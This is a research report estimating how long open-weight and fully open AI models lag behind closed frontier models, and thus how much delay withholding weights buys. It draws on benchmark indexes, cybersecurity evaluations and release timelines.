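# How much delay withholding frontier AI weights buys when training data and code stay open

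## What does withholding weights hold back?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Anyone with the finished weights and enough suitable chips can run, copy and change the model.

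Most developers of the strongest models withhold the weights and sell access over the internet. They do this partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety, since a company that runs the model on its own machines can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Other people can still train their own models, and much of what they need is free to download, including large collections of text, training software, and detailed accounts of how earlier teams built their models. Withholding weights therefore delays others more than it excludes them, though the length of that delay is an open question.

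### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with advisers from more than thirty countries, divides model development into stages. Developers first gather a corpus, mostly text from the web, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material. Next they pretrain a network on the corpus for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

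In post-training, developers train the base model further on worked examples, human judgements of which answers are better, and tasks that software can mark automatically, such as mathematics problems and programming. For longer tasks, they build practice environments, such as a code repository with a bug in it, along with a program that scores the attempt. Post-training needs less computing than pretraining but much more human labour. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

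### Closed, open-weight and fully open

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a hosted service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes using such a model as sending text to a hidden procedure and getting text back. The procedure may include filters and secret instructions as well as the model.

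The developer of an open-weight model publishes the complete weights, a description of the network and enough code to run the model, but not necessarily the code that trained it. Meta's Llama models, for example, came without training code. A fully open model also includes the training data and training code, so that another team can repeat the training from the start. Some models fall between the two, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for which the company published much but not all of the data (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

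Publishing weights and publishing data are separate decisions. Outsiders who have the data and code but not the weights know how to train the model, but they must pay for the expensive computation that published weights would have spared them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that anybody can run and modify an open-weight model, but nobody can reproduce it from scratch without its training data and code.

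A closed release withholds control of the model. Outsiders can't run it out of the provider's sight, retrain it to drop its refusals, or look inside it, but they can still use it for most ordinary purposes. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model works as well as an open-weight one for generating checkable candidate solutions, but is no use for studying a model's internal mechanisms. A mathematician who wants candidate proofs may therefore lose nothing. Someone who wants a model with its safeguards removed has to wait for other weights or find a way past the provider's defences.

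### What a rival needs, and how much of it is public

| What a team needs | What it consists of | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Text and code, cleaned and filtered | Public corpora exist; the frontier laboratories' own mixes are private |
| Training code | Software that spreads one training run over many chips | Public versions exist; the laboratories' own is private |
| Tested recipe | Model size, data proportions, order of stages and many settings that work together | Fully open projects publish theirs; frontier recipes are largely private |
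| Post-training data and environments | Worked examples, human ratings, practice tasks with automatic scoring | Partly; the laboratories' own are private |
| Compute | Chips, and the power and time to use them | No: a team must buy or rent it |
| Staff | People who have done this before | No: a team must hire or train them |

The public entries come largely from fully open projects. Lambert, who helped build one of them, lists Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, SmolLM from the company Hugging Face, Marin, and the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute also published a full post-training recipe, Tülu 3, in November 2024.

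In discussions of withheld weights, "open data and code" means this material. It does not mean that Anthropic or OpenAI has published what went into its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Much of the raw web is available to everyone, but the selection, the private datasets and the generated text are not. An outside team therefore trains a different model on different data and tries to reach the same capability, rather than rebuilding Claude. Such a model is a from-scratch replica in the sense that it is not derived from the withheld weights.

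It is less clear how much the private part of the recipe matters. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data. But Buck adds in a footnote that the makers of open-weight models probably relied a good deal on distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. If so, the gap in methods is larger than the small gap in capability suggests.

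### Delay bought

For a given group and capability, the delay from withholding weights is the date the group gets the capability if the developer withholds the weights, minus the date it would have got the capability if the developer had released them. Only one of these dates ever happens, so a chart of model releases can't show the delay.

The nearest published treatment is *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release policies that holds the release of data and training code fixed. Commey asks when a group can first use an adequate substitute, meaning another model good enough for its purpose. The group could get one through its own development, theft, a leak, distillation, access through a middleman, or a rival's release, and the wait ends when the first of these routes succeeds. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance of succeeding per unit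 of time, independent of the others, so the rates add. If two routes would each take two years on average, the average wait for the first to succeed is one year. An estimate of when somebody will have retrained a match therefore gives the latest date for a substitute, if that route is open at all, and the true date may be much earlier.

Released weights are not useful on the first day either, because a group has to find chips and set the model up. Call that set-up time *L*, and call *T* the time until the group has an adequate substitute in use, counting both from the day of the possible release. With release, the group has the capability at whichever of *L* and *T* is shorter. Without release it waits for *T*. Subtracting gives

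delay bought = *T* − min(*T*, *L*),

which is *T* − *L* when the substitute comes later than the set-up would have finished, and zero otherwise.

People often use three other quantities in place of this one, and a hypothetical timeline shows how much they can differ. The scores are points on some general test.

- **1 January 2030:** a laboratory finishes model A, which scores 100, and starts using it in-house. No other model scores above 90.
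- **1 February:** an independent team starts work on model B.
- **1 April:** the laboratory launches A as a closed model.
- **1 July:** another developer releases C, an open-weight model that scores 95.
- **1 September:** the laboratory launches a closed model that scores 110.
- **1 October:** the independent team releases B with open weights. It scores 100.

Suppose a small security firm wants to use its own machines to search its clients' code for flaws, and a score of 95 is good enough. Model A is large and would take the firm two months to set up, while Model C would take one.

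| Quantity | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay bought, for this firm | 1 June (A would have been running) | 1 August (C is running) | 2 months |
| Lag at release of B | 1 April (a closed model first reaches 100) | 1 October (B matches it) | 6 months |
| Standing lag on 1 October | 1 September (the closed frontier passes 100) | 1 October | 1 month |
| Time the independent team needed | 1 February | 1 October | 8 months |

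The team needed eight months but finished only six months after A's launch because it had started before then, as a competitor with its own plans normally would. The standing lag changes the most abruptly of the four. On 30 September it was almost six months, because the best open-weight model was C and the closed frontier had passed C's score on 1 April, but the next day it fell to one month.

The delay depends on the user. A firm that needed the full 100 points and took two months to set up B would have waited an extra six months, until 1 December instead of 1 June. A firm whose machines could run C but not A would have had no delay, since it could not have used A's weights.

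Published figures are nearly always lags. Haselhorst calculates the lag at release, meaning how many months earlier a closed model had reached each leading open-weight model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, calculates a standing lag. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model so far, finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counts the days since then. This lag averaged about four months from January to May 2026. Both measures help show when substitutes tend to appear, but estimating a delay from either also requires specifying a user, their purpose and their set-up time.

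### Release is permanent, withholding is not

A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall weights it has already published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep them and pass them on. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the provider can fix it for every user at once, whereas each user of an open-weight model decides whether to install the fix. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button", and they do not expect licences to serve as one. They cite reports that Meta's models were used for military purposes in China although the licence forbade it.

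Because published weights are hard to recall, withholding them has value beyond the months of delay. The developer can learn more about what the model can do and release it later if the fears prove groundless. Meanwhile, people lose whatever they would have done with the weights, and that time can't be recovered either. Commey's model includes the permanence of release as a one-off loss. The baseline applies this loss to the open-weight policies and sets it at zero for controlled access, though Commey grants that controlled access can also bring one-off losses, for example from a break-in at the provider. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

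The option to wait also matters less as substitutes appear. In the invented timeline, the laboratory could still decide in November whether to publish A, but B had been available since 1 October with the same score, so the laboratory's decision no longer determined whether outsiders could have that capability.

### The months before launch

Public lag figures count from the day a closed model launches or its scores come out, but the model exists before then. In the timeline, A was finished on 1 January. If the laboratory had published the weights that day, the security firm would have had A running on 1 March. Measured from that date, the delay is five months instead of two. Any estimate of the delay caused by withholding weights therefore needs to state when the weights would otherwise have been released.

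The private lead has varied a lot among real models. Buck reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Buck thought that competition had since shortened such leads, but that they could lengthen again if one company pulled clearly ahead, for instance because its own models were speeding up its research. More recently, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company published its evaluation of the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work.

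Some models have no planned release date. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily but which it had no plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release. By late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones and that insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public benchmark results, which it gives as one reason its estimate may understate the true gap between open and closed models.

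## How far behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

On most measures from 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best public closed models by three to seven months. One model was two months behind on the day its weights came out, while on tests with private questions the gap was about eight to ten months. Much of this spread comes from differences in how people measure it.

Hardly any of the open-weight models in these comparisons are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. The lags therefore measure how quickly well-funded developers with private data catch up, which may be much faster than anyone could with public data and code.

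### Computing a lag

An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score as high or higher on a given scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag for releases from May 2024 to December 2026. It uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* presents as an estimate of general capability across all the tests the company runs.

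Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337 on this index. The first public closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days later. No better open-weight model appeared in the following month, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

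The best American open-weight model on that date was Amazon Ergo, with 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Ergo's lag was therefore 175 days at release and 177 two days later.

The lag depends on which date counts as the release. K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's hosted service from 23 October, with the weights promised for early November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from the hosted launch would cut the lag to 52 days. For a study of withheld weights, the later date is the right one, because K3.1 Pro was itself a closed model until its weights came out on 4 November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* listed it as proprietary before then.

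Raschka's figures for earlier lags at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. They show no obvious trend.

### Epoch AI's index and its two estimates

The Progress Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the version behind the ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

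expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so its scores change faster around the 50% mark.

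| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its difficulty, but it is little help in comparing two models that both score close to 0% or both close to 100%. WeirdML separates models less sharply but covers a wider range. Epoch AI uses models' actual scores to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Two models can then be compared even if nobody has run them on the same tests, provided that other models link those tests. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing budgets.

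The ECI uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for guessing. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* relates the points to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, a gap of eight points would be about a threefold difference in task length.

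In October 2025 Epoch AI announced that open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023. Its calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, or 7 ECI points. In May 2026 it put the average lag for early 2026 at four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI called the new gap slightly larger, but the evidence of growth is weak because four months lies well within the earlier interval and the method had changed. The October figure averages the time open models took to reach each score, whereas the May figure averages the lag over days.

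A more important choice in both estimates is to count an open model as having caught up once the closed one is no longer significantly better. In Epoch AI's October study, DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, therefore counts as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

For the May study, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead of the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous because the closed model could be ahead in 19 out of 20 recalculations. If the open model's best estimate must be strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

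Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows why the rule for matching open and closed models matters so much. Its score was best estimated at 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) from that November. But the 90% interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which included nearly every closed flagship of the following months. Six months is the safer figure for someone who needs a model at least as good as the closed one, while four months is reasonable for someone who only needs a rough equal.

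The averages also combine periods with very different gaps. Until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to rate some of the newest open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so it warned that the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was.

Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. This figure doesn't measure the gap between open and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

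### One model, several lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its results started a debate about whether Chinese developers had caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag on two indexes. Including Raschka's figure, there are four estimates of that lag.

| Scale | Counted to | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Announcement | 1.2–1.6 months |
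| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Publication of the weights | 3.1 months |
| ECI, from preliminary scores | Announcement | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, from trend lines for both countries | Announcement | 6.1 months |

The lags are given as ranges because closed models improve in jumps, and an open model rarely matches a closed model's score exactly. On the Intelligence Index, K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, launched 49 days earlier, and below Claude Fable 5, launched 37 days earlier, so its lag was between 37 and 49 days. Raschka's rule counts from the closed model at or above the open model's score, so it tends to underestimate the lag.

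Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. Short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time, and K3 was very good at these. It also led a ranking for building web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that scaling01 cites, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

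Moonshot's own comparison was similarly skewed. Its 35 benchmarks included 12 for vision, 12 for agent tasks and 8 for coding, but none for long documents, cybersecurity or biology. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12.

A trend on one index also does not carry over to others. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index. Dborin had not taken the forecast very seriously. The average lag across 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, while the Intelligence Index seemed to show open models catching up.

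### Public tests and private ones

When a benchmark's questions are on the web, they can end up in training data, and developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, made after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, gives an idea of how much this matters. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured how long an open model took to reach each threshold after a closed model first did. About 110 of these measurements were good enough to keep.

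Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The gap on both sets was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and thinks this is probably because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, any index made mostly of public tests, including the ECI, understates the lag. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 14 tests, mostly old ones, for which Epoch AI relies on scores reported by developers. But the organization also runs its own tests and collects independent results, which limits cherry-picking.

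The private figure also has problems, most of which overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through other hosting companies rather than the developers' own services, and faulty set-ups there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material, and closed developers may have seen some ARC-AGI questions when testers ran them through the developers' services. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model reaches a threshold early by luck.

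In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American closed laboratories do, because they want to appear right behind them. But he calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their results to overfitting alone, meaning training so closely to the tests that the scores no longer reflect wider ability. He finds the open models strong in use, but less robust than closed ones and more likely to struggle with long stretches of text.

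Lambert expects the measured gap to become less informative as the closed laboratories move into accounting, law and healthcare. Data from practice in these fields is more private than the code on GitHub, and there are few good tests of the work. If he is right, open models could keep pace on the familiar indexes while falling further behind in areas the indexes barely cover.

Lags on public tests look like a lower bound for work that doesn't resemble a benchmark. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of about seven months on a new test that asks about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a task few developers can have targeted. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the firm's own set of benchmarks, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable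 for daily work, partly because of the better software around it.

### A gap that opens and closes

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras because they think a single trend line is the wrong way to look at the gap between open and closed models. Each era began when a closed laboratory found a new way to make models useful. Rivals then worked out what had changed, copied it and caught up. For each era, they chose a set of popular benchmarks, scaled the scores so that the best result was 100, and averaged them.

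In the first era, from 2022 to 2024, progress came mainly from larger models and more training data. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not pass that score until Llama 3.1 405B reached 86 in July 2024. DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o that December, but OpenAI had already released o1-preview in September, starting the era of models that reason at length before answering.

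In the reasoning era, DeepSeek-R1 was initially 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues date the third era, that of agents, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

From this they conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. Three eras and a hand-picked set of tests are weak evidence for that. They start the agentic era with Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 did better on their benchmarks. If GPT-5.2 is the model to beat, the time to catch up fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of well under half.

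The figure for the reasoning era is also open to dispute. Raschka's 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 are counted from the same day, 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The lag was 4.3 months on the Progress Index, where R1 had matched a closed reasoning model by January 2025, but 8.5 months on the SemiAnalysis tests, where an open model took until May.

The evidence for the cycle is stronger than the evidence for the halving. Epoch AI found that the gap had fully closed in summer 2024, just before the first reasoning models reopened it. The gap also shifts by smaller amounts with each round of releases. In October 2026, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and above every other closed model that Willison listed. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached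 a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

An average over several months, like Epoch AI's, smooths out these swings. It is less useful for predicting how long a particular advance will stay private, since a new method may take longer to copy than a modest improvement.

### The lag in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity matters most to the current debate, because developers have given it as a reason for holding models back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models for hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

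AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. They ranged from problems for a technically minded novice to eight that need an expert with at least ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines with no active defenders. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

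| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | About 7 |

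AISI's headline range of four to seven months covers GLM-5.2's results, the better of the two open models. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the range was six to ten months. The narrowing is clearest on the short tasks, where the comparison with GLM-5.2 holds at every level of difficulty. The network tests are weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, but the results don't show whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

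AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make the true lag a little shorter. It also cautioned that the comparison ended before the big jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. It was unclear whether open developers could match those models as quickly as earlier ones.

In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed the open-weight model GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, using a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the closed leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores are based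 on only a few tests.

AISI's July estimate of four to seven months compares release dates, while Barry's October estimate of six to seven months counts back from October. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. The first closed model to pass its score, Mythos Preview, was announced on 7 April, so GLM-5.3 was at most about four and a half months behind when it was released. These numbers are therefore not evidence that the lag in cybersecurity grew between the summer and the autumn.

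People at Anthropic judged that the jump had spread even further. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", less than six months after Mythos Preview was announced. They meant that GLM-5.3 could also build complete working attacks on software without human help. Its score of 160 suggests that it is still a weaker hacker overall, but for someone worried about attacks, the ability to build them unaided may matter more than the remaining five points.

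Test scores can overstate how far open-weight developers lag in hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A low score for that model on a hacking test would partly reflect this decision, so it would be a poor guide to what Moonshot, or a less cautious developer with the same methods, could have released.

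### Models that outsiders have not seen

These lags can be considerably longer when measured from the end of a closed model's training instead of its launch. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with nearly the same general ability. If both are right, Amazon Ergo, which was 175 days behind Fable 5 at release, was more than nine months behind the finished Mythos.

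Open developers also keep their models private for months before release, so a fair comparison of abilities would start from the end of training on both sides. Cloutier and colleagues and scaling01 both suggest that American laboratories may spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones. If so, the lag between public releases understates the gap between developers. Cloutier and colleagues add that such waits go back at least to GPT-4, so they don't explain why open models have been catching up faster in recent years.

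### Looking back and looking forward

Every lag so far measures how long ago closed models were as capable as today's best open model. Someone deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how long open developers will take to reach today's closed frontier. The two periods are equal only if open and closed models improve at the same speed.

Suppose open models are 8 ECI points behind the closed frontier. The backward lag is roughly 8 points divided by the closed frontier's rate of improvement, and the forward lag is 8 points divided by open developers' rate. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot's 13.8. At those rates, the backward lag is just under four months and the forward lag is seven months.

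Estimates differ on whether open or closed models are improving faster. Mozilla used time horizons instead of the ECI and found open models improving faster, with horizons doubling every 3.9 months against 5.5 for closed ones. It put the backward-looking lag at about 4.4 months, during which closed models' horizons grew by a factor of 1.74. At their faster pace, open models would match that growth in a little over three months. The backward-looking lag therefore overstates the time open models need to reach closed models' current level on Mozilla's figures, but understates it on scaling01's.

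scaling01 also made a forecast that outsiders can now partly check. Anthropic had published no standard ECI for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted the company's own version of the index and got 161. Extending the trend for Chinese models gave a date of 7 March 2027 for the first to reach that score, eleven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The 90% range was about nine to fourteen months. Moonshot's own, steeper trend pointed to 23 December 2026, or 8.6 months.

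K3.1 Pro seems to have arrived sooner. It was well ahead of Fable 5 on the Progress Index when its weights came out on 4 November, seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had an ECI of 160, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. The comparison relies on two different indexes, and K3's results showed that these can disagree widely. But if the comparison holds, the forward lag from Mythos Preview was about seven months in general ability, nearly twice the four-month average that Epoch AI reported that spring.

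## How far behind are models rebuilt from open data and code?

The leading open-weight developers use private data, so how quickly they catch up is weak evidence of what a team could do with public material alone. Fully open models, which anyone with enough chips could retrain, are better evidence. Those with enough results to judge came out roughly one to two years after closed models reached a similar level, compared with three to seven months for the best open-weight models.

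Small budgets explain part of that gap, and good public post-training data is scarce. Nobody has yet trained a model on open data with a budget close to a frontier laboratory's, so it is unclear how much the data alone would hold back a well-funded developer.

### The strongest fully open models

Two American non-profits make the best-known models of this kind. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) builds the Olmo series, and Open Athena employs the engineers behind Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Marin publishes its weights, training checkpoints, data recipe and code.

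| Model | Status | Weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Released December 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin Snowball v0.1 | Released October 2026 | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B | Finished pretraining November 2026 | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

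The two Marin models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and so need much less computing than an ordinary model of the same size. The compute column estimates the number of operations in pretraining by multiplying six by the number of weights used per token and the number of tokens. For Snowball, this rule of thumb gives the same figure as *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

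Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The larger "Think" version reasons at length before it answers, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* calls it the strongest fully open model of that type. Ai2 released an improved version, Olmo 3.1, three weeks later. The token count in the table is the total for the three data sets that the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* lists for the 32-billion-weight model.

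Other teams can repeat Olmo 3's training. Wolfe notes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that the release contains everything needed to retrain the models from scratch. Google has since recreated the training run of the 7-billion-parameter model with its own software and chips, as Ai2 reported in October 2026. But Google has more expertise than most teams, and it recreated the small model.

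Marin 535B has the most weights of the three and used the most training tokens and compute. It ran on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. It still needed post-training, so its final capability is not yet known.

Switzerland also has a fully open national model, Apertus. According to Mozilla, a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. In Ai2's tests from November 2025, its Olmo 3 base model did better than other fully open base models, including Apertus and the Marin models of the time.

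### Estimating the lag

None of these models has a score in Epoch AI's table of ECI results up to December 2025. But their developers compared them with models that are in the table, so their lag can be estimated indirectly by looking back to when a frontier model first reached a comparable model's ECI score.

| Fully open model | Released | Comparison | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | Above GPT-4o mini | Up to 11 months on best estimates, but possibly as much as 24 |
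| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 20 November 2025 | Above OLMo 2 32B, below Qwen 3 32B | 11 to 19 months |
| Marin Snowball v0.1 | 29 October 2026 | Level with gpt-oss | About 22 months, with a range of 19 to 26 |

Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, judges Snowball to be about as good as gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. The larger version of gpt-oss, gpt-oss-120b, has an ECI of 139.6. OpenAI's o1 was the first closed model to pass that score, on 17 December 2024, a little over 22 months before Snowball came out.

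The range in the table comes from the confidence interval for gpt-oss-120b, which runs from 134.5 to 142.7. Closed models reached the bottom of that interval in September 2024 and the top in April 2025. OpenAI's own tests fit the later part of this period, since gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini, released in January 2025, and came close to o4-mini, released in April. Counting from those two releases would put Snowball 18 to 21 months behind.

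The true uncertainty is wider, because Snowball and gpt-oss are only roughly matched. In Feuer's benchmark comparison of similar models, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13 and gpt-oss had 8.93, where lower is better, but a difference had to reach 4.14 to be statistically significant. Feuer's charts also suggest that the gpt-oss model was the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. If so, Snowball's ECI is probably below 139.6 and its lag could be longer.

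Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. This is compatible with a lag of 22 months, which is measured from o1 rather than from open-weight models. Gpt-oss, an open-weight model, came out almost fifteen months before Snowball and was between seven and eight months behind o1.

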